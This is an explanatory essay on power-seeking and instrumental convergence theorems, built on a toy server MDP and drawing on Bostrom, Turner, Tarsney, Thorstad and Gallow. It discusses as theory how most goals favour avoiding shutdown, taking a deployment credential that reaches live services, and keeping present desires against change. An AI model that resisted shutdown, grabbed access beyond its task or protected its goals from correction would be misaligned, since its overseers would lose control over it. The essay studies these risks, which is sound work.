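# Which features of agent behavior follow from the environment rather than from goals

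## What can be said about behavior without knowing the goal

An agent is anything that chooses actions and so affects what happens next, such as an animal looking for food, a trader, or a program with access to a company's servers. People usually explain an agent's behavior by its goals, but its surroundings also explain some of it, since they determine which outcomes it can reach, which steps it can undo and what it must pass through on the way. People can study these constraints without knowing the goal. Economists do something similar in turnpike theory, which concerns paths of accumulation that tend to be optimal, as do biologists when they explain why flight evolved independently more than once. Artificial intelligence researchers have taken up the idea because they may have to predict systems whose goals they cannot inspect.

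"The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), gives the classic illustration, an ant crossing a beach on its way home. The ant climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and leaves a track so irregular that a friend shown only a sketch of it might guess that it was made by a skier or a sailing boat. Simon attributed the complexity of the track to the beach. The ant deals with each obstacle as it comes, and he thought that another small creature with its home in the same place might well take a very similar path. He called this an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by checking whether a few simple properties of the ant account for its behavior, and went on to apply it to human thinking.

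Simon's example of an ant walking home across a beach changes the creature but keeps its home fixed. The pebbles explain the detours in the ant's track but not its general direction, so Simon wrote that adaptive behavior mostly reflects the outer environment "in the light of" the agent's goals. The case is harder for an observer who has a perfect map of the beach but doesn't know where the ant lives.

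### A model with the goal taken out

The standard model for such problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards, is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018) describe its parts in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. A *state* describes the situation completely enough that nothing else about the past affects the future. In each state the agent chooses among *actions*, and *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each action. After every step the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over several actions, for every state.

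The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps ahead is worth γ^(k−1) times as much as an immediate one. A reward ten steps ahead therefore keeps about 39 percent of its worth when γ is 0.9, but only about 0.2 percent when γ is 0.5. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, and one with γ at 0 cares only about the next reward.

In this model a goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number. Sutton and Barto defend the hypothesis that everything people mean by goals can be described as maximizing total reward over time. But Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers discounted sums of rewards a fairly specific assumption about what agents want, and instead allows any ranking of final outcomes.

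Removing the rewards leaves the *environment dynamics*: the states, the actions and the rules for getting from one state to another. Sutton and Barto use "dynamics" more broadly, to include rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls the version without rewards a rewardless MDP.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto assign to the environment whatever the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's motors and the machinery that computes its reward. Simon similarly proposed treating a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which thinking adapts, which makes his hypothesis about people much easier to defend. A claim that the environment explains most of some behavior therefore means little until we know whether memory counts as part of the agent or the environment.

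### The server example

Suppose a software agent works on a company's server, and its situation has seven possible states.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| S | Start | S, W, H, D |
| W | Workspace | W, S |
| H | Agent holds a deployment credential | H, S, A, B, C |
| A | Service A | A, H |
| B | Service B | B, H |
| C | Deleted database | C |
| D | Shutdown | D |

A deployment credential is a key that lets its holder change live services. Every move always succeeds, and the agent may stay where it is in any state. C and D are *terminal states*, which an agent can enter but never leave. The *reachable set* of a state contains every state the agent can still get to from there, so S's reachable set has all seven states and D's has only D. A goal is a set of rewards, one for each state, drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. D's reward represents how good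 the agent considers the world to be once it has stopped, which need not have anything to do with how it feels about being off.

The table shows that no agent can get from C back to A, and that none can get from W to A in fewer than three steps. But it gives no reason to expect any particular move from S. Any of the four moves from S is the only best one if the goal gives a reward of 1 to the state it leads to and 0 to all the others. If a goal gives all seven states the same reward, every policy is equally good. Even knowing the goal is not enough, because an agent that pursues its goal incompetently, or acts at random, might do anything the table permits. Predicting which of the permitted moves an agent will make therefore always requires some assumption about the agent.

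In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner imagines having only a few minutes in a hallway with a one-way door to a room of bananas at one end and a one-way door to a room of apples at the other. No plan gets him both fruits, however he thinks and whatever he likes, but this doesn't determine which door he takes, if either. He is arguing against the view, found in discussions of AI risk, that the danger lies in the space of possible plans itself and would be there whatever the AI was like. Turner grants that the world fixes the trade-offs, such as how much chance of success a plan gives up in order to be safe, but whether an AI accepts that loss depends on how it picks plans. Even imagining a successful plan drawn at random requires deciding how likely each plan is to come up, which is already an assumption about the planner.

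A reader of Turner's post replied that counting possibilities can still be a good first explanation. For example, when someone closes an opening between two containers of gas, the particles will be split fairly evenly because so few arrangements are very lopsided. The person's habits hardly matter, although a fast enough device could in principle sort the particles. This seems right, but physicists have good independent grounds for the weights they give to arrangements of a gas. Nobody has comparable grounds for weighting the plans of an unbuilt machine, so the reply makes the assumption look more reasonable but still depends on it.

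### Every goal, most goals, or a class of goals

Once competence is granted, one can say things about agents with unknown goals. Writers often slide between claims of very different strength, however.

Sometimes one action is at least as good as another for every goal. Suppose the agent in the server example is perfectly patient, meaning that it cares only about its average reward over the long run. Waiting one more step in S is never worse for it than entering D now, even if it likes D best, because D will still be one move away. Tarsney proves a general version for agents that maximize expected utility (the average worth of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). If an agent could bring about everything after one choice that it could bring about after another, and more besides, then the more limiting choice is not better for any goal. He acknowledges that real decisions seldom meet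 this condition. Most actions close off something that the alternatives leave open. In the server example, the result fails if the agent is even slightly impatient, because an agent that likes D best then loses something with every step of delay.

The claim that an action is best for *most* goals is far more common, but "most" has no meaning without a way to count goals. Tarsney imagines a goal generated at random under three conditions. Swapping the values of two outcomes does not change a goal's probability, every region of possible goals has a nonzero probability, and complete indifference between all outcomes has probability zero, because a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent. He then distinguishes three grades of convergence, in which an option is at least as likely to be chosen as its rival, strictly more likely, or certain to be chosen. The random rewards in the server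 example meet his conditions, but whether they resemble the goals of agents that people build is disputed.

Another approach is to restrict the goals to a class and describe the behavior they all produce. Sutton and Barto use the convention that a terminal state yields only zero rewards. If C and D follow that convention and every other state has a positive reward, the agent stays out of both under every goal in the class. But the textbook also describes mazes in which the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step before it escapes, so it leaves as quickly as it can. If the server example has a reward of −1 for each step outside C and D, the agent goes straight to D, the nearer exit. The dynamics are the same in both cases, and each prediction comes mostly from the choice of class. That is not a problem if there is evidence that the agent's goal belongs to the class.

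### Instrumental convergence

The best-known claim about agents with unknown goals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom asked how people could predict the behavior of a machine far more intelligent than they are. They might know what its designers wanted and trust that the designers had succeeded, or know that the designers had copied it from a human mind. If they knew neither, he thought, they could still look for means that serve almost any goal. His thesis is that several such instrumental values exist. An agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different situations, so he infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents."

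Bostrom's leading example is survival. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can often do more for it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own existence. But Bostrom adds that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any single running instance. This applies to the server example, where D may have a reasonable reward if other copies will carry on the work.

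Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about "basic drives" in AI systems, but he dislikes the word "drive". People file tax returns because doing so helps with many of their ends, not because they have a drive to do it. In Bostrom's account, intelligence leads an agent to adopt useful means like these. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would help.

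So the thesis combines a claim about goals with a claim about agents, and the step from the first to the second has been criticized. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes *Goal Realization*, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, from *Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Goal Pursuit also doesn't establish how far an agent will go, since most people want some money but very few want to run the world.

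Part of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. If a goal is one aim among several, Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful for that goal. In an MDP, however, the reward function is supposed to contain everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so a competent agent pursues whatever is most useful for its goal overall. But a real system may not have such a complete ranking of outcomes, and if it does, its scruples may make that ranking one of those the count treats as rare.

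### Six goals in seven

In the server example, suppose a perfectly patient agent starts in S with a random goal. It can reach any of the seven states in at most two moves and then stay there forever. The rewards it collects on the way do not affect its long-run average, and moving back and forth between states does not help, since the average of several rewards cannot exceed the highest of them. The agent therefore settles in the state with the highest reward. Because the seven rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, each state has a one in seven chance of having the highest (exact ties have probability zero). The agent therefore shuts itself down by moving to D for one goal in seven, and never shuts down for the rest.

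The same arithmetic applies to the workspace as to shutdown, since six goals in seven have their best state somewhere other than W. But an agent can leave W and cannot leave D. If its best state is elsewhere, it can spend an afternoon in W and move on, whereas entering D puts that state permanently out of reach. Turner and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a robot that may well cross a particular spot in a room but tends not to idle there forever. They also prove theorems of this kind for a large family of environments and define a formal measure of an agent's control over its future, which they call POWER.

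An agent's behavior depends heavily on its patience. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares S, W, H and D, and enters D for one goal in four. Between this and full patience, the agent's choice can change with the discount factor while the goal stays the same. For example, one goal gives D a reward of 0.9, A a reward of 0.95 and every other state 0.1. To reach A, the agent must first spend a step in H, at 0.1, and that step matters more the less patient the agent is. The two routes are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.94. At 0.9 the agent shuts itself down, and at 0.95 it takes the credential and goes to A.

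## Branching: why most goals favor keeping more outcomes within reach

In the server example, a patient agent that starts in S with a random goal takes the deployment credential, which means moving to H, for four goals in seven. It makes that move whenever H, A, B or C has the highest reward, because it can stay in H or go on to any of the other three. An agent that looks only one step ahead moves to H for one goal in four. The patient agent's share grows with the number of states it can reach through H. If the credential gave access to n destinations instead of three, the share would be (n+1)/(n+4), or 87.5 percent when n is 20.

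Counting is easy here because there are only seven states and the agent can stay in any of them. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for finite MDPs in general, including ones where chance affects the moves, provided the environment has certain symmetries. They first describe what an agent can do from a given state, without considering goals, and then ask how many goals each option would suit.

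### What an agent can do from a state

A *visit distribution* records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent in S takes the credential, moves on to A and stays there. The visit to S counts as 1, the visit to H one step later as 0.9, and all the steps in A together as 8.1. If the agent instead enters D and stays there, S counts as 1 and D as 9. The total is always 1/(1−γ), here 10, so policies differ only in how they divide it among the states.

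A policy's value for a given goal is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by that state's reward. For the earlier goal, with rewards of 0.9 for D, 0.95 for A and 0.1 elsewhere, entering D has a value of 0.1 + 8.1 = 8.2, while going to A has a value of 0.1 + 0.09 + 7.695 = 7.885. The goal is used only in this calculation, so the set of visit distributions available from a state describes the agent's options independently of its goal.

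Some of those options are never the single best choice for any goal. A policy that fixes one move for each state can produce eleven different visit distributions from S. In four of them, the agent alternates forever between two states, such as S and W, and settling in the better of the two is always at least as good. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if it is strictly better than all the others for at least one goal at some discount factor, and dominated otherwise. Seven of the eleven are non-dominated, one for each state in which the agent could settle.

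This is also why the number of actions is the wrong thing to count. Suppose engineers add nine more commands in S that do exactly what the shutdown command does. Ten of the agent's thirteen moves in S now lead to D, but D still has the highest reward for only one goal in seven. The extra commands would affect an agent that typed commands at random, raising its probability of shutting down on the first move from 1/4 to 10/13. Even a move with a new effect may not add an outcome. For example, a direct link from A to B would raise A's branching factor from two to three but give a patient agent nowhere new to settle.

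### POWER

Philosophers often understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. For a single goal with reward function R, the agent's ability to achieve it from state s is V*(s, γ), the value of the best policy available there. Their measure, POWER, is an average of this over many goals, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

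Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In D, for example, the agent collects the same reward r forever, so V* is r/(1−γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1−γ), and multiplying by the factor in front gives r. A random reward between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so D has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount factor.

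If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose the best of k states gets an average reward of k/(k+1). In the server example, a perfectly patient agent chooses among all the states it can reach, while a fully impatient one chooses only among the states one step away.

| State | Next states | POWER, fully impatient | States within reach | POWER, perfectly patient |
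|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 4/5 | 7 | 7/8 |
| W | 2 | 2/3 | 7 | 7/8 |
| H | 5 | 5/6 | 7 | 7/8 |
| A or B | 2 | 2/3 | 7 | 7/8 |
| C or D | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

For an impatient agent, POWER depends on the branching factor, and H has the most POWER. For a patient agent, the five states outside C and D have equal POWER because each leads to all the others. States that can reach each other in one step always have nearly the same POWER when γ is close to 1. An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. A patient agent that takes the credential therefore seeks more POWER than one that shuts down, but no more than one that visits the workspace.

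POWER depends on the distribution of goals as well as on the environment, because it is an average over that distribution. If every goal rewarded D and nothing else, D would have the highest POWER.

The definition also assumes that the agent plays optimally, which can give odd results. Some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but few would say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in an appendix with 10^(10^10) actions and a choice between left and right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right side has more POWER because it has three outcomes to the left's two, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the left side gives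 that agent more control.

They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about, which matters for estimating POWER in large environments. If rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent is patient, the starting state's POWER under this definition is 1/2 while the agent still acts at random. The value rises to 3/4 when the agent can find three of the five outcomes, and to 5/6 when it can find all five.

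### What "most goals" means

Tarsney's random goals and the uniform rewards above both start from a probability distribution. Turner and colleagues instead start with any single reward function and rearrange it. A *permutation* reassigns the same numbers among the states, and the *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. Seven different rewards have 5,040 arrangements. D has the highest reward in 720 of these, and one of H, A, B and C has it in 2,880. A patient agent therefore moves to H for four sevenths of the orbit, whether the seven numbers are evenly spread or one is enormous and the others tiny.

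In their terminology, one quantity is at least as great as another for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements make it greater as make it smaller. They apply the same definition to probability distributions over goals, whose orbits also come from rearranging the states. When the states' rewards are independent and all follow the same distribution, rearranging the states leaves the distribution over goals unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so the comparison holds for that distribution over goals.

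This definition is stronger than the everyday meaning of "most" because it must hold in every orbit and nobody has to choose a distribution of goals beforehand. It is also weaker, because an even split is enough, and so is a tie in every arrangement. For the fully impatient agent in S, for example, moving to H is best for "most" goals compared with entering D, but the reverse is also true. Turner and colleagues therefore prove separately, where they can, that the reverse statement fails. Their definition also gives every arrangement equal weight, although they note that people may be much more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

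### The proof by swapping

The central argument is easiest to follow without the move from H back to S. From S, the agent can then make one move that keeps H, A, B and C within reach or another that leaves only D. One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. With the shutdown move, the agent can only enter D and stay there. Swapping D and H turns this into entering H and staying there, which the agent can also do. The H branch therefore contains a copy of the D branch.

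Under the goal above, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers D by 8.2 to 7.885. If we swap the rewards of D and H, entering D is worth only 1.0, while moving to H and staying there is worth 8.2. Going through H to A is worth even more, at 8.605.

The same happens with any goal that favors the D branch. After the exchange, the copy inside the H branch is worth what D was worth before, and D is worth what the copy was worth, which was less. The other options in the H branch can only add to its value. So every goal that favors D has a partner in the same orbit that favors H. No two goals share a partner, because exchanging the rewards again restores the original goal. Therefore, at least as many goals favor the H branch as favor D.

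Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues applies this reasoning to states. If the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals, at any discount factor.

Proposition 6.9 applies it to actions. An action whose visit distributions contain a copy of another's tends to seek at least as much POWER, provided that the agent cannot return to the starting state after taking the more limited action. It also tends to be optimal under a stricter condition. The states behind each action must be reachable only by taking that action, or one with the same effect, in the starting state. This is necessary because the agent usually has other alternatives, such as staying in S or going to W, and the exchange of rewards must not change their value. If the move from H back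 to S is restored, the condition fails, because the states behind H then include W, which is also one move from S.

For both propositions, the reverse statement fails at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 if the larger set has an extra option that is strictly best for some goal. In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room has two connected states beyond the entrance, but the agent cannot stay in one of the left room's states for two steps in a row, so an agent that likes that state best can be in it only every other step. With uniformly distributed rewards, the POWER of the other left-hand state falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as patience increases, while each state on the right keeps a POWER of 2/3. Because the right room contains a copy of the left room and more, going right tends to be optimal at every discount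 factor.

These conditions are hard to meet because a copy has to match the original step by step. In the original server example, an agent in W needs three moves to reach A, but no route worth taking from H has more than two moves, so H's options cannot contain a copy of W's. W's options cannot contain a copy of H's either, because H has four other states one move away and W has only one. Proposition 6.6 therefore does not apply, even though a fully impatient agent has more POWER in H.

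### Where patient agents end up

If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the route no longer matters and the matching becomes much easier. Turner and colleagues use *recurrent state distributions*, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. From S, seven of these are non-dominated, and in each one the agent spends all its time in a single state.

Their Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, both available from the same starting state. It applies when one set contains a copy of the other and no state in either set appears in any of the remaining non-dominated outcomes. Then, for most goals in their sense, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the other. This holds in the server example when the move from H back to S is allowed. The set H, A, B and C contains a copy of D alone, and also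 of S, W and D together.

Corollary 6.14 applies to any state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can also be sure of reaching another such state, then ending up elsewhere is optimal for at least as many goals as ending up in the first state. If there is a third such state, the reverse does not hold. There is no need to search for symmetries, because swapping two such states always turns one outcome into the other.

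The result about shutdown follows from this, because entering a terminal state rules out every other long-run outcome. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its score. If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and the game ends, while in other directions he can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

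The 2021 theorems guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favors the larger set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that this share grows with the number of copies of the smaller set that the larger set contains. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die at once, end with an apple or end with a cherry, and he values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If death is worth 10, swapping its value with the apple's gives one goal that favors survival, and swapping it with the cherry's gives another. Death is therefore best in two of the six arrangements, and survival is best in four.

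In general, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one that suitable exchanges keep separate, at least n times as many goals favor the larger set. In the two-room example, at least three quarters of every orbit therefore avoids shutdown. For the server, the bound is six sevenths, which matches the direct count. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. But their theorem counts only whole copies. H, A, B and C contain one copy of S, W and D, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of only one to one, although the true ratio is four to three. They conjectured a version that would give fractional ratios like this one.

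The number of distinct outcomes in a branch therefore matters a great deal. Thorstad objects that, by the same reasoning, designers could make shutdown attractive by replacing it with a large network of harmless states.

Theorem 6.13 and its corollary hold for perfect patience, and Turner and colleagues left connecting them with discount factors slightly below 1 to later work. In the server example, we can calculate the shares directly if the rewards are independent and uniform. The agent moves to H when (1−γ) times H's reward, plus γ times the highest reward among H, A, B and C, exceeds each of the rewards of S, W and D.

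| Discount factor | Goals for which the agent moves to H | Goals for which it enters D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 21.9% |
| 0.9 | 51.1% | 16.3% |
| 0.99 | 56.5% | 14.5% |
| approaching 1 | 57.1% | 14.3% |

So the long-run result is nearly right even if the agent isn't perfectly patient. At 0.99, the share for H is within a percentage point of its limit. But every destination in this environment is at most two moves away. Outcomes at the end of a long corridor would count as much only if the agent were more patient.

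All these theorems assume an agent that knows its environment and acts optimally in it. Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to other ways of making decisions, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how training changes the result. In a 2023 note added to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner called the post's technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because the post misrepresents what rewards do in training.

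### When POWER and popularity part

For most goals, the best move can lead to a state with less POWER than the alternatives. The server example shows this if we remove the move from H back to S. An agent in H can then reach only H, A, B and C, so for a patient agent the POWER of H falls from 7/8 to 4/5. S and W stay at 7/8, since an agent in either of them can still reach every state. Yet the agent still moves to H for four goals in seven, because the best state for those goals is H, A, B or C.

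An agent that always maximized POWER would never take the credential. It would stay in S or W forever, keeping every outcome within reach but never choosing one. An agent with a goal has no use for most of those outcomes. If it likes A best, it is no worse off for losing access to W and D. POWER averages over all goals, including those for which that loss would be serious.

The post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives another example, credited to Rohin Shah. Someone can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career but also leaves college open for later. Suppose that only careers carry rewards, that the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, and that the person is patient. Trade school then has a POWER of 3/4, because all three careers are still possible, while college has 2/3. But for two-thirds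 of goals, the best career is one of the two that require college, so the best plan is to go straight there, since trade school would only add a detour.

An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives the same figures for an abstract environment. Moving to the state with the higher POWER, 3/4, is optimal for one third of goals, while moving to the state with a POWER of 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds. The two measures can differ because the share of goals depends only on how often a move is best, while POWER also depends on how much reward the agent can expect afterwards.

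Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out that an earlier interpretation of the theory overlooked this difference. The post concedes that the college example rules out any theorem that agents simply seek the future states with the most power. Where agents tend to go depends on where they start, and a powerful state may be too far out of the way.

A reader's comment under the post describes a link that does hold when rewards are independent and uniform. One can divide a state's POWER into contributions from the different paths, each counted over the goals for which it is best. If one set of paths contributes 2K times as much as another, it is best for at least K times as many goals. But calculating the contributions already requires knowing how many goals favor each path, so the link helps little in predicting what agents will do.

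POWER and the share of goals agree at one kind of fork. If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, then for patient agents the action with the larger set tends to be optimal and to give the agent more POWER. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common where actions are irreversible. In the server example without the return from H, the choice between H and D is such a fork, and H is optimal for more goals and gives the agent more POWER. The choice between H and W is not such a fork, because an agent that goes to W can still come back and take the credential.

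## How the result depends on the way goals and outcomes are counted

In the server example, a patient agent takes the deployment credential for four goals in seven, because four of the seven states lie in the branch that starts with H. An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent used the credential might record A, B and C as a single state. That leaves five states, two of them in the H branch, so the same agent now takes the credential for a minority of goals, two in five, even though the server hasn't changed.

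Other descriptions change the figures again. Suppose the agent can pick one of seven colors for the standby light as it shuts down. The original table leaves out the light, but an engineer could list each color as a separate state. Someone else might count every sequence of three moves as a separate outcome, since an agent could care about its route as well as where it ends up. If the values of the outcomes on each list are drawn independently from the same distribution, the shares are as follows.

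| What counts as a separate outcome | Goals for which the agent takes the credential first | Goals for which it shuts down at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven states | 4 in 7 (57%) | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| The same, with A and B as one | 3 in 6 (50%) | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| The same, with A, B and C as one | 2 in 5 (40%) | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| Each state and each color of light | 4 in 13 (31%) | 7 in 13 (54%) |
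| Each sequence of three moves | 14 in 33 (42%) | 1 in 33 (3%) |

With sequences of ten moves, the agent shuts down at once for only one goal in 48,392.

### Which description is right

One could try to choose the description from the dynamics alone by merging two states whenever swapping their names leaves the table of moves unchanged. On this server, the rule merges only A and B, which gives a share of exactly one half. But the rule would also merge twenty interchangeable services into one, and the argument from branching depends on counting them separately.

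A better rule is to separate two outcomes if the agent can choose between them and might care about the difference. For example, the world can go on in many ways after the agent stops, but those differences give the agent no extra options if it can't choose among them. But this rule makes the count depend on the agent. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A, B and C under some goals and values them independently under the rest. If the indifferent goals make up more than five twelfths of the total, getting the credential is no longer the best choice for most goals.

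The comparison between the H branch and shutdown alone depends less on how outcomes are counted. Merging A, B and C reduces the ratio from 4:1 to 2:1 but doesn't reverse it. Splitting shutdown into several states, as the colored lights do, can reverse it. Thorstad proposes doing this on a larger scale by replacing shutdown with a network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. He argues that Dreamland poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If most agents would enter it, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states hardly differ and value them alike, then the number of states isn't a good guide to behavior, and it matters little that shutdown is only one state.

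Defenders could accept that Dreamland's states are too alike to count separately, but reply that the outcomes open to a running agent differ in ways that matter for many goals. This is plausible, but it is a claim about goals that the environment's dynamics don't establish.

### Random desires over whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow counts outcomes as finely as possible. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Each outcome is a complete way the world could be, including Sia's own choices, and a desire function gives each of these worlds a number. Gallow calls this a "grand world" decision, as opposed to a "small world" decision, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome. He prefers grand worlds because an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculation to dismantle humanity, and a coarser description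 of outcomes could rule out that preference in advance.

Gallow draws Sia's desires at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it, and knowing how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes others. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. In a choice among n acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the best, which is a quarter for three acts and an eighth for four. But with three or more acts the chances need not be equal, and Gallow finds three biases.

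Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the values of the worlds it might lead to, and an average of many independent values usually lies near the middle. An act with many possible results is therefore less likely to be the best or the worst. Gallow proves this for normally distributed values. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, and a third is equally likely to lead to either of two other worlds. Sia then chooses the uncertain act for about 30 percent of desires and each of the certain acts for about 35 percent. If the uncertain act had more and more equally likely results, its share would fall toward a minimum of 25 percent.

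Sia also tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later. In Gallow's example, it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and it must take one, nine of its ten plans begin with waiting, so it waits under nine in ten of the desires it could have.

Sia's last bias is toward keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. Two thirds of the possible sets of desires would therefore lead Sia to keep them, if the values of all three worlds follow the same distribution.

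Gallow thinks these biases give little support to the fear that a superintelligent agent would cause a catastrophe by default. They don't directly favor survival, resources or technology. If a safe option keeps Sia alive but ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette gives it the same choice again, the bias toward acts that leave more choices later favors roulette. New technology can make the future harder to predict, so the biases can count against developing it. A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents force it to make decisions. And an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

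### Whole plans and first moves

A reader commenting on a posted draft of Gallow's paper *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the even split between any two acts shows much less when each act is a whole plan. The server example supports this objection. A patient agent has seven plans worth considering, and a random goal is equally likely to favor either of any two, yet four of the seven begin by taking the credential.

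The reader's own example was an agent with a million moves, each of which slightly edits the state of the world. The agent can use its first move to get technology that makes all later edits larger. Nearly all the best plans might begin with the technology, even if any two plans were evenly matched. Gallow answered that the number of plans could favor such an opening while its unpredictability counted against it, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader replied that neither effect arises if the environment is fully known and both openings leave the agent with the same number of actions.

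But in that case the technology helps only if similar worlds tend to have similar values. If every history had an independent value and each opening led to equally many histories, neither opening would have an advantage. The reader had proposed random goals that can have this structure, which Gallow's independence condition excludes. Other readers objected to the condition itself, arguing that worlds that share features should not be valued independently. They seem right about any goal a system is likely to have, since an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. But once goals have such structure, the biases depend on what the structure is, and not knowing the agent's goal is no longer enough to settle how to count.

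### Why power often gives no ranking

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier criticism of the theorems, which also appears in Thorstad's working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney accepts that the general claim about power lacked a satisfactory proof and tries to give one that doesn't depend on a particular kind of environment.

Tarsney uses decision trees, in which the agent chooses at some points, chance determines what happens at others, and every path ends in an outcome. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a list of the outcomes' probabilities. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider". The table compares two options, X and Y, for an agent with a random goal that meets his conditions.

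| How X gives more power than Y | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | X more often than Y |
| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range, so X can improve on them in any direction | X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery in a relabeled copy of Y's range, and others | X at least as often as Y |
| A relabeled copy of Y's range lies strictly inside X's | X more often than Y |

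Relabeling, which means exchanging outcomes as in the proof by swapping, can produce a tie even when X offers more. For example, suppose Y gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is a relabeled copy of Y, and the second is an additional option. But the agent picks Y if it prefers outcome one to outcome two, and X if it prefers outcome two to outcome one.

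When option X includes all of option Y's lotteries without relabeling, merging outcomes cannot make Y the better option. Splitting them can, because an agent may care which option it took. In Gallow's grand worlds, different acts never lead to the same world, so one option never includes the lotteries of another. Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney comes from how finely each describes outcomes. Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power, and grants that if they exist, no result can hold with certainty. He suspects the weaker results would still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect such a dislike than a liking.

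Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are seven possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other six equal chances. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/3, leaving each of the others at 1/9. An agent that is easy to please, valuing one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, does better with the first option, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 8/9. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, does better with the second, which gives it 1/3 rather than 1/6.

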